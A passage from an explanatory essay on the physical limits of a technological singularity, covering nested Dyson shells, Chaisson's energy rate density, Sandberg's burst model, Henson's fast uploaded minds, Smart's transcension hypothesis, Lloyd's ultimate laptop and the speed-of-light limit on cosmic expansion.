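(1/T₁ − 1/T*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T*.

The temperature of the inner shell cancels out, and the total computation is exactly what the outer shell could have done alone. Erasing a bit produces the same amount of entropy at any temperature, as *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) also notes, and the entropy the whole system can export depends only on the star and the outermost shell. If the engines that turn light into electricity are less than ideal, inner shells reduce the total.

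Nesting does help computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit, if the energy they need per operation does not depend on temperature. The same energy can then do useful work in each shell before it escapes. Wright calculates that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, could together do work at 3.56 times the star's output. An unlimited number of shells between the same temperatures could reach 5.4 times.

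Most of this gain requires far more area, since the 10 K shell needs 100 million times the area of the 1,000 K one. The inner shells gain much more for their area. By Wright's formula, a single shell at 300 K can use 95 per cent of the star's output. Adding another at 1,000 K raises this to 153 per cent and needs less than 1 per cent more area, if computers can run that hot. Bradbury's design therefore suits computers like those of 2026, which use thousands of times the Landauer minimum, but loses this advantage as computers approach that minimum.

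An inner shell may still be worthwhile for perfect computers because it would shorten signal delays. Wright's result means that these computers can do some of their erasing close to the star without reducing the total. He recommends a single outer shell because each additional one adds overheads such as navigation, but he does not count the time that shorter signal paths would save. The table applies his formula to the Sun to show the time saved.

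| Temperature of outermost shell | Radius in Earth–Sun distances | Time for a signal to cross | Most bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 2.6 minutes | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 29 minutes | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 100 K | 15 | 4.3 hours | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 30 K | 170 | 2 days | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 10 K | 1,550 | 18 days | 5 × 10⁴⁸ |

The 300 K row is close to the figure of about 10⁴⁷ per second at 290 K in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023). In *Dyson Spheres* (2020), Wright points out that a large, cold sphere extracts more work from the starlight and needs less work for each operation. But going from 1,000 K to 10 K multiplies the computing by only 120 and the delay by 10,000.

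Astronomers have continued to propose computers on this scale. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a design by Laughlin and Adams with layers of computing material in the dust around an old, swollen star. The computer would be roughly the size of the solar system and operate at about 100 K.

The matter available for a solid shell would run out well before the shell was large enough to cool to 10 K. A shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun needs about one Earth mass, and doubling the mass of a shell raises its computing rate by only about 20 per cent. Excluding the Sun, the solar system contains about 28 Earth masses of material other than hydrogen and helium. A one-centimetre shell made from all of it would have a radius of about five Earth–Sun distances and a temperature of about 170 K. It could erase 3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second, and a signal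 would take an hour and a half to cross it. Thinner shells could be larger and colder, but signals would take longer to cross them.

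## A small, intense singularity that uses up local resources

A singularity could be a small amount of matter that uses energy at an enormous rate. Planet-sized computers and shells around stars, by contrast, use a lot of power because they are so large, but very little per kilogram. Energy rate density (Φ) measures this intensity as the power a system uses divided by its mass. A human brain uses about 20 watts and weighs 1.35 kilograms, so its Φ is about 15 watts per kilogram.

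### From the Sun to an AI rack

*Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (Chaisson, 2011) proposed Φ as a measure of complexity for everything from stars to societies. Total power would rank a star far above a flower, even though the star has a simpler structure. Dividing power by mass reverses the order. The Sun emits 4 × 10²⁶ watts but has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so its Φ is only 0.2 milliwatts per kilogram. Gene counts also fail as a measure of complexity, since an apple has about 57,000 genes and a human about 22,300 (Chaisson, *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, 2014).

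The table converts Chaisson's figures from ergs per second per gram and adds a current AI rack. The values for computers come from *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012).

| System | Φ in watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants, on average | 0.09 |
| Human body | 2 |
| ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s | 6.4 |
| Human brain | 15 |
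| Laptop, about 2010 | 28 |
| Human society | 50 |
| Car | 100 |
| AI rack, 2026 | 100 |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 |
| Fighter jets, from the F-86 to the F-35 | 2,600 to 8,200 |

The figures for fighters are rough, because Chaisson estimates their power from their thrust, at 500 watts per newton.

For the AI rack, I use the GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 NVIDIA processors. The computer maker Lenovo lists the power of its version as 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155 kilowatts. iFactory's *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide*, a vendor's page, lists the weight of such a rack as 3,000 pounds, or 1,360 kilograms. At 135 kilowatts, Φ is therefore about 99 watts per kilogram. The weight is plausible, since the 27 trays of processors and switches weigh 675 kilograms by Lenovo's figures, and the frame, power supplies and cooling pipes add to that.

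The result depends heavily on which parts of a machine are included in its mass. A bare processor chip that gives off 100 million watts per cubic metre has a Φ of about 43,000 watts per kilogram. A whole rack has a lower Φ because most of its mass is equipment to supply power to the chips and cool them.

Chaisson finds that Φ has risen throughout the history of the universe, and faster in each new phase. He estimates it at about 4 watts per kilogram for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago, 10 for early farmers, 30 for industrial societies two centuries ago and 200 for the richest countries today. He thinks energy helps drive the process, because systems that can use a larger flow tend to outlast those that cannot.

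### One milestone among many

On Chaisson's graph of these values, machines rise faster than human societies and have recently overtaken them. He concludes that a technological singularity is near, but by this he means one of many major milestones in evolution. Earlier ones include the first stars, the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms and the beginning of language. He sees no reason to think the next milestone will matter more than those did.

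He also declines to predict what it will bring. Chance plays a part in all evolution, and he considers his data too imprecise to tell whether machines will replace people, merge with them or live alongside them. He thinks coexistence is quite possible, since plants and animals adapted to each other without either eliminating the other.

In Chaisson's data, Φ for any one kind of system often climbs steeply for a limited time and then flattens, tracing an S-shaped curve. No single kind shows endless exponential growth, and the long rise across cosmic history is probably the sum of many such curves. He thinks growth may already be slowing for societies and for machines, taken separately. Theodore Modis, who has spent most of his career studying S-curves, goes further in a comment published with Chaisson's chapter. He argues that the successive curves are getting shorter, takes this as a sign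 of saturation, and expects the growth of Φ to slow soon.

Chaisson also believes that every kind of system has an optimal range of Φ, and that too little energy starves a system while too much destroys it. In a star ten times as massive as the Sun, Φ rises from 0.06 watts per kilogram during hydrogen fusion to 0.18 with helium, 0.26 with carbon and 0.4 with oxygen, and the star eventually explodes as a supernova. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014) says computer chips face a similar danger because designers pack them ever more densely and pass more energy through them.

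### Objections to Φ as a measure of complexity

Modis calls Φ the best attempt he has seen to quantify complexity rigorously, but he says nobody will believe some of its results, such as that riding a bicycle is ten times more complex than playing the violin, or that a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal. Chaisson's figures are 20 watts per kilogram for cycling and 5 for the violin, so the ratio is four rather than ten, which is not much more plausible.

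Chaisson accepts the result for jets. He says an aircraft that flies and computes very quickly may well be a hundred times more complex than a thinking mammal, because it does things no mammal can do. He adds that Φ does not measure intelligence. But the factor of a hundred comes from Φ itself, so it is not evidence that Φ measures complexity.

Some historians object that the complexity of machines is artificial and differs in kind from natural complexity. Chaisson answers that people are part of nature and so are the things they make. His argument is stronger, since the same physics governs a heart and a pump. But it doesn't resolve the problem of simple machines that use a lot of power. A one-kilogram electric kettle that draws two kilowatts has a Φ of 2,000, twenty times that of the AI rack. Chaisson excludes pencils and mousetraps because they are not systems that keep running, but he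 sees no reason why a lawn mower should be less complex than a person.

Other critics point to species or devices that lie well off his curves. He replies that variation is normal and that each type of system has a range of values, which can overlap with those of other types. The overlap is awkward for his view that any living thing is more complex than any star, because the massive star in its oxygen-burning stage has more than four times the Φ of an average plant. If every exception counts as ordinary variation, it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory.

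The figure for human society also involves a debatable choice. It divides the world's energy use by the mass of people alone, leaving out buildings, roads and machines. Chaisson compares this to leaving out clothes when weighing a body, but clothes use no energy, while buildings and machines use most of the energy he counts. Human-made objects weigh roughly a trillion tonnes, and including them would lower Φ to about 0.02, below the value for plants.

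Φ also doesn't reflect gains in efficiency. Chaisson notes that his laptop roughly matched the computing speed of early supercomputers such as the Cray-1. The laptop needed 60 watts, while the Cray-1 drew up to about 22 kilowatts in each of several cabinets. Yet the laptop's Φ was 28 and the Cray-1's was 32, so the laptop counts as slightly less complex by this measure.

These objections weaken Φ as a measure of complexity, but Φ, in watts per kilogram, still determines how hot a machine runs and how long its fuel lasts.

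### If Φ kept rising

In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg works out what would follow if Φ grew exponentially, as the number of transistors on a chip has done:

Φ(t) = P(t)/M(t) = Φ₀eᵏᵗ.

P is the system's power, M its mass, Φ₀ the starting value and k the growth rate. Φ can rise because the power grows or because the mass shrinks, so an extreme Φ does not require much energy.

A sphere of density ρ produces ρΦ watts in each cubic metre. Putting this into the formula for the cooling-limited radius gives

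R = 3σT⁴/(ρΦ).

Each doubling of Φ therefore halves the largest sphere that can cool itself. Its mass falls to an eighth. The power falls to a quarter, because each remaining kilogram uses twice as much. If the sphere works at the Landauer limit, it erases P/(kT ln 2) bits a second, where k is now Boltzmann's constant, and the total follows the rule

bits erased per second ∝ T¹¹/(ρ²Φ²).

The eleventh power of temperature comes mostly from the size of the sphere. At a given Φ, doubling the temperature allows 4,096 times the power but only doubles the energy of each erasure, so the sphere can erase 2,048 times as many bits. Very hot machines that do not melt therefore have a large advantage in this model.

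Pumped cooling changes the numbers, but at a fixed temperature the computing rate still falls as 1/Φ². A coolant that carried a thousand times as much heat would allow only ten more doublings of Φ before the radius shrank to the same size.

Fuel sets another limit. Einstein's formula E = mc² gives the most energy that any mass can release, about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram. A system that lived on its own mass-energy would use it up in

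Mc²/P = c²/Φ

seconds at its current rate. The mass cancels out, so a planet and a pebble with the same Φ would last equally long.

Suppose Φ starts at 100 watts per kilogram, about the level of the AI rack, and doubles every 18 months. The table uses a temperature of 3,600 K and a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, similar to that of light rock. Its last two columns show how long a full supply of fuel would last at each year's rate.

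| Year | Φ (W/kg) | Largest radius | Most bits one sphere can erase per second | Full conversion of mass | Hydrogen fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 143 m | 7 × 10³¹ | 28 million years | 200,000 years |
| 12 | 26,000 | 56 cm | 10²⁷ | 110,000 years | 780 years |
| 24 | 6.6 million | 2.2 mm | 1.7 × 10²² | 430 years | 3 years |
| 36 | 1.7 billion | 8.5 micrometres | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 years | 4 days |

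After 36 years, the remaining mass-energy would last 1.7 more years at that year's rate of use, little more than one doubling period. The largest sphere that could cool itself would then be about 17 micrometres across, roughly twice the width of a red blood cell. At room temperature (300 K), the maximum size would shrink from a radius of 7 millimetres to a width of about three atoms, so a machine at that temperature would have failed years earlier.

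Nobody knows a practical way to turn ordinary matter completely into energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7 per cent of the mass-energy, and at that yield the fuel would run out after about 25 years. A rocky body contains almost no hydrogen, and fusing its oxygen and silicon into iron would release less than 0.1 per cent, so its fuel would run out before year 21. Full conversion would release more than 140 times as much energy as hydrogen fusion, but the supply would last only about 11 years longer.

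### Local detonations

The shrinking radius applies to a single sphere, and each step leaves surplus material. The first sphere has a mass of 24 million tonnes, and the last about five billionths of a gram. If the builders discarded the surplus at each step, the machine would shrink to almost nothing, having used less than one tonne of mass-energy in total.

They could instead keep dividing the material into smaller spheres, far enough apart to cool. Each time Φ doubled, eight spheres could replace one. Each of the eight would use a quarter of the original's power, so together they would use twice as much. The total computing rate would keep rising, although each sphere did less computing. Heat would still limit how tightly the spheres could cluster, and signals would take longer to travel between them.

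Sandberg describes the loss of mass with the equation dM/dt = −MΦ/c², leaving out any new material the system gathers. If the cloud of spheres starts with the original 24 million tonnes, it has used only 8 per cent of its mass by year 30. Its power peaks halfway through year 36 at 1.2 × 10¹⁹ watts, almost a hundred times the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and then drops as the fuel runs out. The cloud releases more than 70 per cent of its total energy in a little over five years around the peak.

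The cloud needs a radius of at least 300 kilometres to radiate the peak power at 3,600 K. A signal takes about two milliseconds to cross a cloud of that size, roughly 2,000 times as long as it took to cross the original sphere.

Sandberg thinks Chaisson's trend, if it continued, would lead to a brief local "detonation" rather than a lasting state. As Φ grows, each compact unit gets smaller and burns its fuel faster, so the process needs dense, rich material nearby and quickly exhausts it. Gathering material from outside does not solve this, because exponential growth in Φ eventually outruns the supply that an expanding system can take in.

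Sandberg thinks that whether a burst stays local depends on the long-term goals of those who set it off. Energy would not be much of an obstacle to spreading. Accelerating one tonne to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, about one part in five billion of what the 24 million tonnes could release. A machine sent out before the peak could start another burst elsewhere. The bursts would spread if each started more than one other on average, and die out if each started fewer than one.

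Bursts could also repeat in the same place. Hydrogen fusion leaves 99.3 per cent of the mass behind, mostly as helium, so a later civilisation with better technology could use this leftover material as fuel. A burst that drew on sunlight stored over a long period could begin again once the store had refilled.

Sandberg guesses that life and intelligence will always fill whatever niche they find and use its resources as intensively as possible. He expects this to cause instability and depletion, but also expansion. Competition would encourage such intensive use, since a rival may get the fuel that one group saves.

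Without rivals, there is much less reason to hurry. At a given temperature, a joule can erase the same number of bits whether a machine uses it this year or in a million years, so a burst delivers results sooner but doesn't produce more of them. A burst at 3,600 K produces far fewer results than slower computation at 300 K, because each erasure takes twelve times as much energy. A civilisation that cared about its total amount of thinking would have good reason to avoid the burst.

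### How fast Φ actually grows

The weakest premise is that Φ will keep doubling every year or two. In Chaisson's own figures, Φ rose from 6.4 watts per kilogram for ENIAC to 28 for the laptop, just over two doublings in more than half a century. Doubling every 18 months for fifty years would have multiplied it by about ten billion. The figures do not support his claim that the rise of Φ in computers parallels Moore's law and may even be the underlying reason for it.

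With the 2026 rack included, Φ has risen fifteenfold in 80 years, doubling about every 20 years. It has risen no faster in other machines. Fighter jets roughly tripled their Φ in about 60 years, and American cars went from 61 watts per kilogram in 1978 to 91 in 2004.

One recent sign of faster growth is the elevenfold rise in the power density of AI servers that the IEA reports for 2020 to 2025, which is equivalent to doubling every 17 months. That figure does not measure power per kilogram, and part of the increase probably came from switching from air to liquid cooling. Liquid already carries away about 90 per cent of the heat in Lenovo's rack, so the switch can add little more. Five years of steep growth could also be the middle of an S-curve, in which case growth will slow.

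If Φ doubled every 20 years from 100 watts per kilogram, it would take about 400 years instead of 36 to reach the point where the remaining mass-energy would last only one more doubling period. Engineers would have that time to change course, and Φ would have to double 20 times without leveling off to reach that point.

Greater intelligence also does not seem to require a much higher Φ. By Chaisson's figures, a mouse's brain uses about 10 watts per kilogram and a human brain about 15. The brains of animals from insects to whales stay within a factor of a few of 10 watts per kilogram, although their masses differ by a factor of about a million. Evolution produced human intelligence mostly by adding brain tissue and organising it differently. Computers have improved mainly by doing more computation per joule, so their power per kilogram can stay the same or even fall.

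The model also assumes that the system burns its own mass. But every living thing and machine in Chaisson's table takes in energy from outside, and he defines Φ as a flow through an open system. A computer that runs on sunlight can keep a high Φ for as long as the star shines, if it can shed the heat. The fuel limit then applies to the star, whose Φ is only 0.0002 watts per kilogram. Cooling would limit the size of each computer unit, but the computer would not detonate.

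## Civilisations that turn inward instead of spreading

A small computer that runs on sunlight and sheds its heat could keep working for billions of years without using up its surroundings. Some writers think advanced civilisations would choose to stay small. The engineer Keith Henson argues that fast minds would have to live close together to talk to one another. The futurist John Smart argues that progress leads every civilisation towards smaller and denser systems, and finally to something like a black hole.

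### Delays for sped-up minds

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, an essay for *H+ Magazine*, Henson supposes that people will upload copies of their minds to computers. He estimates that the brain works at the equivalent of about 200 cycles a second. A slow chip, running at 200 million cycles a second, might therefore run a mind a million times faster. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the consequence as a fall in the subjective speed of light. To a mind sped up a million times, light would seem to travel 300 metres a second, a little slower than sound in air.

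The table shows how long a signal would seem to take to go out and back.

| Destination | Actual round trip | Mind 1,000 times faster | Mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth, along the surface | 0.13 seconds | 2 minutes | 1.5 days |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 1 month |
| Across the diameter of the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 23 days | 63 years |
| A star 10 light-years away | 20 years | 20,000 years | 20 million years |

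For a millionfold speed-up, Henson gives delays of three days for the Earth, two months for the Moon and 2,169 years for the Earth's orbit. The first two are about twice the correct delay and the third is 34 times too long. His figure for the star is right, and the corrected delays still rule out conversation with anyone on the Moon.

Henson takes two seconds as the longest acceptable round-trip delay in a telephone call. For minds running at a million times human speed, everyone in a conversation must therefore be within 300 metres of everyone else. He pictures a sphere 300 metres across that holds 28 million minds in a single layer on its surface, each in a cube 10 centimetres wide. Each tenfold increase in speed cuts the population to a hundredth, so a community running 100 million times faster than a human brain would have 2,800 members.

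Henson allows each mind 20 kilowatts, which adds up to about 565 gigawatts, ten times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. He expects these communities to settle in the deep ocean, because a litre of seawater per second would cool each mind and warm up by about 5 °C. The total flow would exceed that of the Mississippi. A community could also cool itself in space, though less conveniently. The sphere would have to glow at 2,400 K to radiate its heat from its own surface, but its builders could instead pump the heat to about 1,200 square kilometres of radiators at 300 K. The radiators could extend far beyond the 300 metres because the minds wouldn't communicate through them.

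Henson's figure of 20 kilowatts is optimistic. If a brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, as Takahashi estimates, a millionfold speed-up takes 10²² a second. The AI processors of 2026 would need about 700 megawatts for that, and present transistor technology would need 2 megawatts even at its maximum efficiency. At the Landauer limit, with 100 bits erased per operation, 3 kilowatts would be enough, so Henson's figure is physically possible, but only with a new kind of chip.

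Henson expects people to compete to think faster, because quick thinking is attractive and useful, until they reach the limit. He points to high-frequency trading firms, which moved their computers into buildings near New York's main internet connection to save a few microseconds. Those firms pay heavily to be close to a market, but they also place computers beside exchanges in other cities and countries, so they have many small sites instead of one.

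### Why delays might not keep fast minds at home

A long delay prevents conversation but not travel. An uploaded mind could pause itself for the journey, or travel as a radio signal to a machine that rebuilds it, and experience no delay. Distant groups could also exchange long messages, as people did when letters took months.

A fast mind does not have to be impatient, either. A reader of *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* objected that an AI unable to deal with slow processes would be of little use, and that what matters is whether a project is worthwhile in the long run. One of Henson's readers pointed out that Magellan's backers did not sit idle during his three-year expedition. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster could manage a thousand times as many projects while it waits.

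In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg objects that a civilisation with several levels running at different speeds might, as a whole, find the universe's pace convenient, even if everything outside seems frozen to its fastest members. Human beings already work like this, making twenty-year plans even though a neuron that can fire 100 times a second could fire 60 billion times in that period.

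A better argument for staying at home is that investment there can grow faster. Sending a machine to a star 10 light-years away and getting anything back takes at least 20 years. In that time, resources invested in a home industry that doubles every year would grow a millionfold, so the mission would have to return at least that much to be worthwhile. But growth at home cannot continue for long, because energy use that starts from humanity's 20 terawatts would equal the Sun's entire output after 44 doublings. Once local growth has stopped, distant stars are the best investment left, unless the civilisation can keep improving what it does with the same matter and energy.

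### The transcension hypothesis

Smart believes that such improvement can continue much further. *The transcension hypothesis* proposes that a universal process guides all sufficiently advanced civilisations into "inner space", and its subtitle says that they "invariably leave our universe". *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021) describes the destination as increasingly local, miniaturised and dense systems with an ever richer inner life of simulation, feeling and consciousness.

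Smart argues from biology. Evolution is experimental and hard to predict, while an embryo's development follows a reliable course. Identical twins turn out alike even if they grow up apart, although chance affects countless details of their growth. Smart thinks the universe may be a system that reproduces and develops. If so, civilisations would differ in their details but pass through the same main stages, as embryos do.

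Smart expects STEM compression to continue, with each new system doing more with less space, time, energy and matter. The philosopher Clément Vidal, who works with Smart, connects this trend with the Barrow scale, which ranks civilisations by how small a thing they can manipulate. According to Centauri Dreams, Vidal thinks there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones. The Planck length, below which current theories of space and time probably fail, is about 35 orders of magnitude smaller than a person, while the observable universe is only about 27 orders of magnitude larger.

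Even if a civilisation can build at much smaller scales, the Bekenstein bound limits how much information it can store there. Halving the radius of a region while keeping its energy the same halves the maximum information it can hold. Making parts smaller has improved computers because engineers started very far from this bound, but those gains must eventually end.

The historical trend also supports only half of Smart's claim. Each computing operation now takes far less space, but the industry as a whole has so far not shrunk, and its total electricity use has kept rising.

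Smart expects compression to end in domains like black holes. He cites speculation by a few astrophysicists that a civilisation there could connect "instantly" with all the others that had made the same choice. They could compare what they had learned and perhaps create something new, possibly another universe. Relativity offers some basis for the "instant" connection, since time passes more slowly near a black hole and a long wait outside could seem short to someone there. But the effect is hard to use. For a billion outside years to pass as one, a computer near the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would have to hover about 25 metres from its edge, against a pull more than 300 trillion times the Earth's gravity. A computer far from any black hole could skip the wait by switching itself off. A civilisation willing to wait a billion years to meet its neighbours would also probably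 not be deterred by the time it takes to reach a nearby star.

No known physics provides a way to leave the universe or make a new one. The hypothesis predicts that the sky will look uninhabited, because if every advanced civilisation turns inward, none will spread between the stars or enclose large numbers of them in collectors. Astronomers have found no signs of either so far, but they would also find none if there were no other civilisations.

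### One kilogram at the limits of physics

How much a civilisation could gain by compression depends on the best computer that a given mass can form. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" is a hypothetical computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its mass-energy of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules limits it to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

The laptop's memory depends on how many distinguishable states the litre can be in, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to its maximum entropy. Lloyd estimates the entropy by assuming that the whole kilogram has turned into light. Radiation in a volume V at temperature T contains aVT⁴ joules, where a is 7.57 × 10⁻¹⁶. Setting this equal to E gives

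T = 5.9 × 10⁸ K,

nearly forty times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. The entropy of the radiation is

S = 4E/3T = 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin,

and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

If the laptop uses all its memory, each bit can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimetre box, and in that time each bit can flip nearly ten billion times. Even a computer this small would therefore have to split its work among parts that rarely communicate.

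Correcting the laptop's errors would be far harder than reaching its maximum speed. The laptop has to radiate away the record of every error, and at 5.9 × 10⁸ K its surface can emit about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits a second. It would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. At that error rate it would radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, as much as the Sun, which has 2 × 10³⁰ times its mass. It would need an external source of the same power, because its own mass-energy would last less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would need to run well below its maximum speed.

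### The same kilogram as a black hole

Compressing the laptop shortens the distance that signals have to travel. The limit of compression is a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, over 500 billion times smaller than a proton. The energy is the same, so the maximum is still 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but the memory falls to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about five petabytes. A signal can travel around the hole in about the time it takes to flip a bit, so every part can respond to every other part at each step.

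Stephen Hawking showed that black holes also evaporate by emitting radiation, and the smallest evaporate fastest. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and perform at most about 10³² operations. A 100-megawatt AI site of 2026 would take around 2,000 years to perform that many. As it evaporated, the black hole would release as much energy as 21 million tonnes of TNT.

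| One kilogram used as | Most operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| Radiation filling one litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The last two rows are evidence against Smart's endpoint. Compressing a one-litre computer into a black hole adds no operations and leaves only one part in 500 trillion of its memory. It does speed up communication between the parts, but that matters only for problems that can't be divided up.

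Large black holes store more bits per kilogram than small ones, because their memory grows with the square of their mass. One with the mass of the Earth would have a radius of nine millimetres and could hold about 10⁶⁶ bits, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ that the Earth could store with one bit on each nucleus. But reading the result would mean waiting for the hole to evaporate, which would take more than 10⁵⁰ years. A civilisation that wanted such a memory would also have a reason to collect matter from far away, since doubling the mass would quadruple the storage.

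### What anyone could build

Lloyd stresses that his figures are upper limits and that computers might never reach them. His maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second assumes that Margolus and Levitin's theorem limits the speed of every computer. The physicist Stephen Jordan argued in 2017 that suitably designed quantum computers could avoid this limit, so the maximum may not be absolute. Known physics does not rule out the laptop, but nobody knows how to turn a kilogram of matter into light, contain it at a thousand times the pressure in the Sun's centre and use it to run a program.

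The black hole is even more doubtful. No known technology could compress a kilogram that far, and the result could be read only if information survives inside the hole and comes out, scrambled, in the radiation. Lloyd says that settling whether it does will require a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not yet have. The maximum speed may also be lower than he thought. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* includes additional effects of gravity and puts the limit at about 10⁴⁷ operations per second for a one-kilogram black hole.

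Ordinary matter is a more realistic target. Small quantum computers have already stored single bits on atomic nuclei and flipped them as fast as the energy of the interaction allows. Lloyd calculates that a kilogram of such matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second if each nucleus held a bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second. Cooling would still be a severe problem, because a one-litre cube at 300 K radiates only about 28 watts, enough to erase 10²² bits a second. Without pumped cooling, it could erase only one bit for every 10¹⁸ operations. It would also need an enormous number of connections, because reading the entire memory through a single channel at 10¹² bits a second would take 300,000 years.

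If Lloyd's ceilings hold, they limit how long inward progress could last. An AI rack that uses 100 watts per kilogram, with chips as efficient as those of a 2026 site, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilogram. That is some 83 doublings below Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter and 118 below his ultimate laptop. If performance doubled every year, inward growth would end in little more than a century. Lloyd's extrapolation, which assumes a doubling every two years, gives about 250 years, though he considers it highly unlikely that the trend will continue that long. Both periods are very short compared with the billions of years that stars will keep shining. Once its computers reached the limit, a civilisation could grow further only by gathering more matter and energy.

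### The need for every civilisation to agree

Some members could leave even if most preferred to stay. Tim Freeman, replying to Henson, accepts that an organised community of fast minds may have to be small but denies that growth requires organisation. He argues that if each community founds more than one other that is equally inclined to expand, computers will eventually fill the universe, run by "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms". A community that never moved could still send machines to collect fuel and raw material.

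The same difficulty arises between civilisations. Centauri Dreams (2012) points out that the zoo hypothesis, which proposes that aliens have a policy of leaving us alone, fails if a single civilisation ignores the policy. The idea that every civilisation turns inward likewise fails if one spreads instead. Suppose there are 1,000 advanced civilisations, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of turning inward. The chance that all of them do is about 0.004 per cent. For even odds that all of them turn inward, each would need a 99.93 per cent chance.

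Centauri Dreams describes one way the zoo hypothesis could still work, through the influence of a first civilisation with a long head start. Such a civilisation could perhaps also discourage expansion. But to enforce a ban on expansion throughout the galaxy, it would have to spread through the galaxy itself.

Smart would reject the assumption that the choices are independent. If development guides all civilisations, they turn inward for a common reason, and having more of them does not make an exception much more likely. Alex, a reader who debated Smart's essay with him, accepts that shared physical constraints produce similar results, such as the body shapes of sharks and dolphins, but doubts that anything comparable constrains abstract thought or social life. He also expects robots to dominate space, because they can survive there unprotected, lie dormant on long journeys and send their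 minds ahead at the speed of light.

Smart replies that development sets limits within which chance operates. For example, the range of mating strategies in a species is predictable, even though individual choices of a mate are not. He also argues that networks are hard to stop. Mass extinctions destroyed most species but little of life's genetic diversity, and technical progress continued in Europe after the fall of Rome. He calls his views speculative and says there is little science today to prove or disprove them.

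The replies about networks explain why progress might survive a catastrophe, but not why it should lead inward. The reply about limits has a different weakness, which another of Smart's examples illustrates. He notes that the police can predict crime rates block by block, but not what any one person will do. Such a forecast allows for some crimes, whereas the transcension hypothesis holds only if the number of civilisations that expand is almost exactly zero.

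## An expansion through the universe

An inward turn keeps a singularity small only if nobody breaks away to gather more matter and energy. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil expects people to do that. He divides history into six epochs, and in the last, intelligence from Earth spreads outward and turns the matter it meets into computers. He thinks the expansion will soon approach the speed of light, and he leaves open whether anyone will find a way around that limit.

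In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg hopes for something similar, a phase transition in which life and intelligence take over the non-living universe, with humanity as one of the starting points. He also sketches a calmer version, in which people might work out most of physics and AI within a few decades and then spread for billions of years, using ever more energy while their knowledge grows much more slowly than at the start.

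### Unused resources

Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and as far as anyone knows, their light goes unused.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition would push civilisations to expand. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he supposes that colonists move outward in short hops. Those who burn local resources to launch new ships sooner stay ahead, leave little for their pursuers and found more of the later colonies. If even one group prefers to keep moving, then after many generations the whole frontier consists of groups selected for fast expansion, whatever the civilisation at the centre wants.

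### Why the speed of light ends exponential growth

An expansion at speed v reaches a radius R = vt after a time t. If matter has the same average density everywhere, the amount within reach grows with the volume, as t³. To double the volume, the radius must grow by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so each doubling takes

0.26R/v.

Unlike under exponential growth, each doubling takes longer than the last.

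| Radius | Time to double at the speed of light | Time to double at half that speed | Yearly growth at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 2.6 years | 5.2 years | 31% |
| 100 light-years | 26 years | 52 years | 2.7% |
| 1,000 light-years | 260 years | 520 years | 0.27% |
| 10,000 light-years | 2,600 years | 5,200 years | 0.027% |

Even an economy that spread outward at the speed of light could grow by 2.3 per cent a year only until its radius reached about 120 light-years. One that doubled every year would outgrow its supplies at a radius of less than four light-years, before it reached the nearest star.

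Matter is spread unevenly. The disc of the Milky Way is only about a thousand light-years thick, so once an expansion is larger than that, the number of stars it has reached grows as t². At radius R and speed v, the next doubling takes 0.41R/v, which is 4,100 years for a radius of 10,000 light-years at close to the speed of light. After the expansion fills the galaxy, there is almost no new matter to reach until the next galaxy.

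Nikolai Kardashev, the astronomer who proposed the Kardashev scale, assumed that energy use grows by 1 per cent a year. At that rate, a civilisation that already used the full output of its star (Type II) would need the output of a whole galaxy (Type III) about 2,300 years later. A signal from Earth takes some 75,000 years to reach the far edge of the Milky Way. A civilisation expanding at the speed of light would cover about 0.2 per cent of the galaxy's disc in 2,300 years.

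### Matter gained and matter used up

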